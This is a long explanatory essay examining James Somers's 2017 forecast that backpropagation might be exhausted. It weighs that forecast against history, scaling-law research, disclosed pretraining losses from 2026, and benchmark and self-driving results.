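# James Somers's "Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?" and its forecast of a plateau in AI

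## What the essay argued and how backpropagation works

*Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* is an essay by James Somers, a writer and programmer in New York. MIT Technology Review published it on 29 September 2017. Somers argued that nearly every recent success in artificial intelligence rested on one technique, backpropagation, which was already 30 years old. He raised the possibility that researchers had got most of what they could out of it, in which case progress in AI might level off.

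The occasion for the essay was the opening of the Vector Institute, a research centre in downtown Toronto where companies such as Google, Uber and Nvidia would sponsor work on commercial uses of AI. The institute was in Toronto because Geoffrey Hinton was. Hinton, then 69, was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who spent most of his time at Google. Jordan Jacobs, one of the institute's founders, told Somers that people would one day look back on Hinton as the Einstein of AI. Money was arriving faster than Jacobs could ask for it. Standing on the institute's bare floor, Somers felt he was at the beginning of something, but he suggested that it might be the end instead.

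### How a network learns to spot a hot dog

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit holds a number, and each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Deep learning means training networks that have several layers of units between input and output.

Somers explained backpropagation with a program that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The photograph is black and white, 100 pixels by 100, so the input layer has 10,000 units, each holding the brightness of one pixel. Above it are a few layers of a few thousand units each, then a top layer of two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". The weights start out random, so when the network is given a picture of a piano, the numbers passing up through the layers may well produce a high value in the "hot dog" unit. Correcting that error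 requires working out which of the network's millions of weights to change.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Backpropagation works back from the output to the input, calculating how much each weight contributed to the loss. Gradient descent then changes every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Somers, like many people, used "backprop" for both steps. After training on millions of labelled pictures, the network becomes good at the task. Units in its first layer come to respond to edges, those in later layers to corners and shapes, and eventually some to things like an open bun, although nobody programmed them to.

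### One update in numbers

A small version of the network is a chain with one input, one middle unit, one output and two weights. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.8. The middle unit gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, then half the squared error, a common choice of loss, is ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.

Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss, which changes with the output at a rate of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The second weight multiplies a middle value of 0.5, so its gradient is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30. The first weight multiplies the input, 1, and affects the output through the second weight, 0.8, so its gradient is −0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = −0.48. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss.

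Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size from each weight. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight becomes 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74 and the second becomes 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. The output rises to 0.74 × 0.95 = 0.703, and the loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.044. A second update would bring the output to about 0.93. The steps have to be small, because with a step size of 5 the first update would raise the output to 6.67, far past the target.

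The calculation used the −0.6 twice, once for each weight, and this reuse is what makes deep learning practical. If the hot-dog network's second layer has 3,000 units, there are 30 million weights between its first two layers alone. Nudging each weight in turn to measure its effect on the loss would take 30 million runs of the network for a single picture. Backpropagation finds all the gradients with a small multiple of the computation needed for one run, however many weights there are. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle, and quotes a rule of thumb from the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone.

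The toy chain leaves out the curved or kinked function that units in a real network apply to their input before passing it on. Without that function, a stack of layers would be purely proportional and could do no more than a single layer. Backpropagation accounts for the function by multiplying in its slope at every unit. If the slope is zero everywhere, no error signal passes back through the network, a problem that mattered a good deal in the 1960s.

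*Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of ways to compute derivatives by program, treats backpropagation as essentially a case of a general method for differentiating a computation by working backwards from its result. Backpropagation doesn't require layers or any particular network shape, data or task, so it is slightly odd to speak of using it up. The improvement people get by following its gradients could still run out, in whatever networks they can think of and afford to train.

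### The argument

Somers got from the technique to the forecast in six steps.

1. AI in 2017 was deep learning. Translation, speech recognition, image recognition and game playing all traced back in some way to Hinton's work.
2. Deep learning was backpropagation. Jon Cohen, a computational psychologist at Princeton, told Somers that "literally everything" in the field was based on it.
3. Backpropagation was old. Hinton's breakthrough paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams came out in 1986.
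4. Recent gains were engineering, "even tinkering", more than science. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto compared the field to bridge-building before physics, when somebody's bridge stays up with pillars and pillars become the fashion.
5. The systems' understanding was thin. A program that captioned a pile of doughnuts correctly looked at a girl brushing her teeth and reported a boy with a baseball bat.
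6. So the technique might be nearly exhausted.

The first two steps were roughly true in 2017. The third is true but proves little. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, which Yuxi Liu, in *The Backstory of Backpropagation*, traces to a Leibniz manuscript of 1676, yet nobody expects the chain rule to stop being useful. By Somers's own account, backpropagation had also been producing dramatic results for only five years.

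Tinkering is also weak evidence of a coming plateau. Builders improved bridges for a very long time before they understood the physics. Duvenaud also said that deep learning had recently begun to move into actual understanding, which is, if anything, a reason to expect more progress.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, where the inference has a gap. A bad caption in 2017 shows what a network of that size, with that training, could not yet do. To conclude that the technique was exhausted, Somers also needed evidence that such failures persist as networks, data and computing power grow, and he offered none. He had himself attributed the 2012 breakthrough to increasing computational power.

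### What exactly was the forecast?

In the essay's two-sentence central passage, Somers wrote that it was worth asking whether "we've wrung nearly all we can out of backprop", and that if so, this "might mean a plateau for progress in artificial intelligence". This forecast is conditional and tentative, and it gives no date for the plateau, no measure of progress that should flatten, and no probability, so taken literally it could hardly turn out false. The future time frames in the essay come from other people, such as Jacobs, who expected Hinton's reputation to be secure after 30 years.

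Somers's essay does suggest a forecast, which can reasonably be read in two ways. On the plateau reading, progress built on backpropagation would soon level off. This fits his early remark that "maybe we're not actually at the beginning of a revolution" and might be at the end of one. On the new-ideas reading, progress could continue only with ideas beyond backpropagation. The magazine's subheading supports this reading, since it said that keeping up the pace "will require confronting AI's serious limitations". So does the last third of the essay, where Somers looked for the next big thing among "ideas that don't really work yet".

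If systems trained with backpropagation keep improving rapidly, the forecast would be wrong if read as predicting a plateau. It might still be right if read as saying that further progress needs new ideas, depending on what counts as a new idea. If a new idea has to replace backpropagation, the test is whether the leading systems still train with it. If adding something to backpropagation is enough, almost any progress confirms the forecast, since researchers change something in every system they build.

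The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, shows how much depends on this. Its inventors published it in June 2017, three months before the essay. It is trained by backpropagation, yet in *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) call its core mechanism, attention, "a transformative addition to the neural net toolbox".

Somers's reasoning mostly supports the stricter test. He described the big leaps in backpropagation's development as technical improvements and credited the results to backpropagation itself, so by the same reasoning a transformer is one more improvement to it. But one of his candidates for the next big thing was Hinton's capsules, a new way of arranging the units in a network, which is also an addition to backpropagation. The text therefore doesn't settle which test to use. The fairest approach is to ask whether anything displaced backpropagation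 and, separately, how much later progress needed inventions as well as more computing and data.

### The history behind the forecast

Somers placed his forecast within a short history of neural networks. The Perceptron, a neural network whose development began in the 1950s, raised hopes of human-level machines. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that networks with only an input and an output layer could perform just the most basic functions. Nobody knew how to train deeper networks, and most researchers gave up. In 1986 Hinton and his colleagues showed that backpropagation could train them, but computers were not fast enough until 2012, when Hinton and two students beat the best image-recognition systems and the AI boom began.

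Somers did not generalize this into a theory that AI booms end in "winters", the field's word for periods when interest and funding collapse. Editors added that framing when the essay was reprinted in Japanese in MIT Technology Review's *What is AI?* (2019), giving it a new title about whether a "third winter" was coming.

Somers's outline gets the dates right, but the causes he gives are less certain, and anyone using the last stall to predict the next one needs to know the causes. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field was already in trouble before *Perceptrons* appeared. The group at the Stanford Research Institute quit in 1966, when the funding for its machine ran out. Frank Rosenblatt, the Perceptron's inventor, had failed to attract larger grants "well before" 1969, according to an official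 at the Office of Naval Research, his main backer. The large grants were going to symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit rules. Olazaran describes *Perceptrons* as the last push. The book contained little about networks with more layers beyond a pessimistic hunch. Papert himself, in *One AI or Many?* (1988), wrote of the "fairytale resonances" of the usual story.

The units of the 1960s were also a technical obstacle. They imitated nerve cells by jumping from 0 to 1, and a step has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, which leaves backpropagation no usable slope. Liu quotes an interview in which Bernard Widrow, who spent years trying to train a two-layer network of such units, said "we would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

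Others had discovered backpropagation, or come close, before Rumelhart did. Seppo Linnainmaa worked out the backward calculation in a master's thesis, written in Finnish, in Helsinki in 1970. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long computation, and he never promoted the method as an efficient way to compute gradients. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, was applying the idea to neural networks by about 1971. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky, who was not interested, and that his thesis committee eventually agreed the method would work but found it too slight for a doctorate. He got his degree in 1974 by using it to forecast nationalism. Rumelhart rediscovered the method in 1982 without knowing about this earlier work. Hinton says he first responded by explaining to Rumelhart why it wouldn't work. Hinton has never claimed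 to have invented it first. Cai and Yuan (2020), in *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, quote him calling it a rare case of an academic who feels he has had too much credit.

Backpropagation's mixed origins are not much use for predicting where the next idea will come from. Somers wrote that it grew out of models of how animals learn, and he reported Hinton's view that the next advance would also come from biology. But Linnainmaa's version came from numerical analysis, and control engineers had closely related methods by the 1960s. Psychology also has some claim to it, since Rumelhart was a psychologist and Werbos says he was trying to put Freud's "psychic energy" into equations.

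Neural networks also produced results between 1986 and 2012. NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights, learned to pronounce written English in the 1980s and appeared on television. In 1989 a network learned to read handwritten postal codes, and in 1992 the program TD-Gammon reached the level of the best human backgammon players. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton also cite speech recognition, where two graduate students using graphics chips slightly beat the best existing system on a standard test in 2009. By 2012 Google had put a deep network into voice search on Android phones. They credit that year's image-recognition victory to more than faster computers. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected over a million labelled images, and Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's two students, made very efficient use of graphics chips. The network also used units with a simpler response function, which made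 training faster, and a technique called dropout, which kept it from memorising its examples. Otherwise it was the kind of network that LeCun had been developing for years.

The field had two long gaps, which ended for different reasons. Before 1986 it lacked an idea, or at least anyone willing to use the one Werbos was offering. Hardware seems to have mattered less. Papert said dismissively that the demonstrations of 1986 "could have been done in 1970 with ease". In a discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy* on the forum LessWrong, one participant estimated that training TD-Gammon took about 2 × 10¹³ operations. By the same participant's figures, 1960s magnetic-core circuits could have done that in two or three days, although a computer engineer in the thread thought such special hardware would have been unaffordable. After 1986 people had the idea but lacked data, computing power and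 a few refinements.

The first gap fits the new-ideas reading, but the second counts against it, since a technique that had seemed stuck for decades succeeded largely because people ran it on bigger machines with more examples. Neither gap matches what Somers had in mind for 2017, which was a method that works and has plenty of money and computing power behind it, but then stops producing progress.

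People who knew the subject as well as anybody had forecast limits to backpropagation before, and by 2012 they were plainly wrong. In 1988 Papert warned that the new neural-network theories might be "built on quicksand", since all the successes were on toy-sized problems and no analysis showed that they would scale up. Minsky told Olazaran that backpropagation "cannot learn anything difficult". The one earlier stall had causes that no longer applied, so it is weak evidence that another would follow. For Somers's worry to come true, larger networks with more data and computing power would have to stop producing better results, which researchers could measure.

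## Training experiments: what more computing, data and new methods bought

Nine weeks after Somers's essay, researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu published such measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Joel Hestness, Sharan Narang, Newsha Ardalani and colleagues, 2017). They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task, they trained networks on small random portions of the dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time and searching for the best network size at each step. On every task, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, so each doubling reduced the error by about the same percentage.

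Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law. Its exponent sets how steeply the error falls as the data grows. The Baidu exponents ran from about 0.07, for language modelling, to about 0.35, so doubling the data removed between 5% and 22% of the error. The group expected each curve to flatten eventually, at a level set by noise in the data. Better network designs lowered the curves but didn't seem to make them steeper.

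Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, extended the method in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their networks had from 768 to 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and their datasets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law with network size (exponent 0.076), dataset size (0.095) and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (0.05). Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network had little effect on loss.

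At DeepMind, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. These had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula for a model with N weights and D training tokens was

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The 1.69 is a floor, the part of the loss that comes from text being unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a network and too little data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its network term is 0.052 and its data term is 0.251, for a total loss of 1.993. Hoffmann's group used about the same training compute on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its terms are 0.083 and 0.163, for a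 loss of 1.936, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test they ran. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra computing into larger networks, so for two years the field had been building models too big for their data.

### Diminishing returns without a plateau

Suppose loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, as in the 2020 paper. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute, which is a very poor return by most standards.

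Yet the formula contains no plateau. The fifth tenfold increase takes off the same 11% as the first, so returns diminish steeply but improvement continues, at least within the range that people have measured. A plateau would appear as a bend, with large models doing worse than the line drawn through the small ones. A company whose budget keeps multiplying will see progress continue, even if it seems to have stopped to anybody with a fixed budget.

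The fits disagree at larger amounts of compute. The 2020 formula has no floor, but Hoffmann's has one at 1.69, so under it no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. Only the part above the floor can shrink. If size and data grow in the best proportion, that part falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The million-fold figure therefore exaggerates how hard it is to remove the errors that a network could in principle stop making.

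A small drop in loss can also mean a large change in prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after the first three words, and the overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text. An 11% fall in loss, from 2.0 to 1.78, raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 16.9%. Over 100 tokens those gains multiply, making the whole passage about 3.6 billion times more probable. An 11% lower loss therefore shouldn't be read as an 11% better model, though these figures don't establish how much more able the model is.

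### The plateau calls of 2022 to 2025

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, revived the plateau forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He objected that scaling laws, unlike laws of physics, were observations that might stop holding, and that scale improved next-word prediction, not comprehension. GPT-4 provided a good test of the first objection within a year. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. A loss curve is less able to answer the second objection, because loss measures how well a model predicts the next word.

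The next predictions of a plateau drew on people inside the industry. In November 2024 The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was improving on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The worry was about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students on the 2012 image-recognition network, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that "Everyone is looking for the next thing." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on social media that month that there was no wall. In December Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

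OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Many users found GPT-5 underwhelming. In *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (The New Yorker, 2025), Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that scaling no longer brought worthwhile gains and that companies had turned to refining models they had already trained.

One reply was that GPT-5 had not tested scaling. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had used less computing to train the newer model and had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Those stages include reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the better ones more likely. Another reply was that measured progress had sped up. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into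 one score, and in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* the best score grows almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared fitted curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The later stages of training had apparently improved the models more than a new underlying model had.

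### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Outsiders couldn't check the claims about pretraining until late 2026, because the companies kept their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He also proposed loss as a shared measure for deciding when companies should slow down. Perplexity is loss expressed on a different scale. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had held out of training.

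The older part of that record supports the people who said pretraining had stalled. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to the German outlet KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and GPT-4o, in 2024, had 0.904. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training done after pretraining.

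In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI-testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and Astra about 47%.

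Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 scaling paper. The table gives some of the figures from a Chinese press account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the versions available to the public. The losses are comparable only within a company, since each company measured them in its own way.

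| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The late-2024 reporting was therefore right about pretraining at OpenAI, but it failed as a forecast for AI, because ability rose quickly while pretraining loss barely changed, and the loss later began falling again.

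People disagree about why it began falling again. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly due to a backlog and may not last. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. Its best released model went only from 0.250 in April to 0.237 in the autumn, not much faster than in earlier years, and the impression of a sharp turn depends largely on unreleased models.

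Some of OpenAI's drop may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a change in how the models split text into tokens. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Recent models also train more on code, which could make them look better on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 models with publicly available weights on code, web text and other material, and the choice of text made little difference to the results.

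### What the new methods added

The disclosed charts plot loss against date. Raschka would have preferred to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the decline in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Three methods account for most of the difference between the networks Somers described and today's language models.

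Language networks before the transformer, mostly of a type called the LSTM, processed text one token at a time and compressed it into a running summary. In a transformer, each position in the text can draw directly on every earlier one, and the network uses the content to compute how much to take from each. Training can also process all the positions at once, which suits graphics chips. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

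Text-prediction pretraining removed the need for people to label the data. In Somers's example, somebody had to mark each picture "hot dog" or "not hot dog", but when a model learns to predict the next word, the text already contains the right answer. The training set could therefore grow from about a million labelled images in 2012 to trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks let models improve beyond imitating text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers against a known result or runs the code, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Ronald Williams, one of Hinton's co-authors in 1986, published a basic rule for this in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms* (1992). In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI applied the approach to a pretrained model, and the model's success rate on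 a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Transformers, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning all still rely on backpropagation. It works through a transformer's attention as it does through any other layer, and next-token loss is an ordinary loss function. Reinforcement learning uses it too, even though no gradient can pass through the program that checks the answers. The score only determines how strongly to encourage or discourage an attempt, and backpropagation then computes how each weight affects the probability of the tokens in that attempt. On the strict test, which requires a new idea to replace backpropagation, these methods don't support the new-ideas reading.

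### How much came from scale and how much from ideas?

The looser test is whether progress needed inventions at all. The answer is a matter of degree, and people have tried to measure it, usually in terms of efficiency. A new method that reaches the old result with a third of the computing counts as a threefold gain.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain, David Atanasov and colleagues (2025) placed many tests and finished models on a single scale by fitting a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model. They estimated that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

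Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson, Jayson Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind such gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an older estimate that new methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed innovations from small networks and measured the effect, they could account for less than a factor of 10, and a survey of other published improvements added less than another factor of 10. They found much of the rest by training transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

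In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how a method's benefit can grow with scale. A method might save about 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and be four times as efficient in one of 10^25. Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs only shifted the curve, and Gundlach's group found the same for many innovations, but the transformer apparently changed its slope. Credit can't be divided cleanly between the transformer and the extra computing, because the computing would have achieved much less without the transformer, and hardly anyone would have noticed how good the transformer was if runs had stayed small.

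In a smaller experiment, most of the improvement came from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data contributed a factor of 12 and better models a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 44 times in six years, whereas a sixfold gain each year would compound to nearly 47,000 times.

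The two results conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han's baseline was GPT-2, already a transformer, so their comparison excludes the largest gain that Gundlach's group found. Their runs were tiny, used only public methods, and left out reinforcement learning. They also think that better designs mattered mainly because they made huge runs possible, a benefit that small-scale efficiency tests can't measure. Careful data selection, they add, may matter less for large models. Still, if data drives pretraining, Sutskever's remark that there is only one internet needs an answer. Companies now train partly on text written by models, but Patel and Han didn't test how much such text can help. If it can't help much, they write, the main source of pretraining gains will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

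Ivanov's 19 models can also be used to separate progress in pretraining from progress in everything after it. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best publicly available models. This suggests that about half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) came from outside pretraining. It is uncertain whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models.

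Kaplan now gives ideas more credit than he might have when he wrote about the scaling laws. According to 机器之心, he argues that better methods have accounted for most of the growth in ability in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is good evidence about Anthropic because Kaplan has access to training records that outsiders don't, but it comes without a calculation that others could repeat. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Part of the computing has therefore shifted from single training runs to the search for better methods.

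On the looser test, the new-ideas reading holds up well, because more computing with the methods of 2016 would have achieved far less. It holds up less well as a warning that the field lacked ideas, since the largest single gain anyone has identified came from a design that was already three months old when Somers's essay appeared.

### What loss leaves out

None of these curves measures ability directly. Ivanov points out that a model which never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss but could still be arbitrarily capable. The mismatch is milder in real systems, but still clear. METR's analysis, as 机器之心 summarises it, found no speed-up in the capability index to match the speed-up in OpenAI's loss, so a given improvement in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability.

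Researchers can predict a model's loss before training much better than they can predict which skills it will have. Loss is the average error across all the model's guesses, most of which are about ordinary words. An error that invalidates a proof may add no more to the loss than an unusual adjective does. A model with a low loss can therefore still fail in the way Somers thought most telling, by writing a fluent caption that mistakes a toothbrush for a baseball bat.

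## Tests and working systems: the weaknesses the essay named

The toothbrush caption was one of several failures that Somers listed in his MIT Technology Review essay. Changing a single pixel, or adding noise too faint for a person to see, could make an image recogniser fail. Self-driving cars could fail in conditions they had never encountered. Machines had trouble with sentences that called for common sense, and they needed millions of examples to learn what a child could learn from one. These complaints are specific enough to check, unlike the forecast itself. If backpropagation was nearly exhausted in 2017, most of these weaknesses should still affect networks trained with it today.

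### Captions, pixels and noise

Machine captions really were poor. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) describe a 2015 contest in which people judged captions for everyday photographs. The judges thought the best program's captions were at least as good as a person's for about 27% of the pictures. They said the same of 64% of captions written by other people. The program had already beaten humans on a standard automatic score, which counts phrases shared with human captions, so that score no longer showed how far programs lagged behind people.

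Newer tests use pictures that are harder to read. On a chart-reading test called Chartography, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 44.8%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For ordinary photographs, the closest comparison to the toothbrush example is an anecdote in Somers's *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (2025). A friend of his who needed to turn on a playground sprinkler found a shed full of old pipes and valves and sent ChatGPT a photo. It identified a backflow preventer and pointed to a yellow ball valve near the bottom, which turned out to be the right one. That is much better than mistaking a toothbrush for a baseball bat, though one success doesn't establish how often such answers are wrong.

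Tiny changes to a picture remain a much harder problem. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found that changing one well-chosen pixel could make a network give a wrong answer for about 68% of the pictures in a standard set of very small images, and for 16% of larger photographs. Researchers test resistance to faint noise by letting an adversary shift every pixel by a small fixed amount and measuring how many pictures the network still gets right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reached about 46% on small images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74%.

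The error rate under attack fell from 54% to 26% in seven years, while the best networks classified nearly all the unaltered pictures correctly. Bartoldson's group also fitted scaling laws to accuracy under attack and found that it levelled off at about 90%. They concluded that getting much closer to that by scaling up existing methods would take an impractical amount of computing. This is close to what Somers was worried about, though only in one part of the field. The test itself also accounts for part of the limit. Some of the alterations had spoiled the image, so people shown the altered pictures seemed to level off near 90% too.

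### Sentences that need common sense

The standard test for this in 2017 was the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. With "small" in place of "big", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. In the first formal contest, in 2016, the best entry got 58%, not far above guessing. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. Gary Marcus, who said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, is a co-author. He and his colleagues accept that machines have beaten the test but don't conclude that machines have common sense.

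They had reason to be careful, because a test can't detect further progress once models score near the top. People also post test questions online, and companies train models on what is online, so a high score may partly reflect memory. One way to check is to alter familiar questions slightly. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. Apple researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on questions altered this way. Those models are now old, so the finding is mainly a reason to be cautious about high scores.

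Common sense about physical things has improved more slowly. In 2025 Somers described a DeepMind video model that mixed paints correctly but showed a glass bouncing when it should have shattered. Ida Momennejad, a cognitive neuroscientist at Microsoft Research, gave language models a virtual walk through a building and asked them about routes and shortcuts. They tended to fail or invent paths in all but the simplest layouts. Models have since improved rapidly on at least one related test, a robotics simulation called RoboDojo Sim. Anthropic lists 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for Fable 5.2, though many attempts still fail.

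### Self-driving cars

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, completed 1,528,823 driverless taxi rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Driverless cars are hard to compare with human drivers because federal rules make companies report many bumps that ordinary drivers would not mention to the police. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore read the description of each driverless incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They put only 22% of the crashes in the "reportable" or "maybe" categories. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per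 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the same figures. The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

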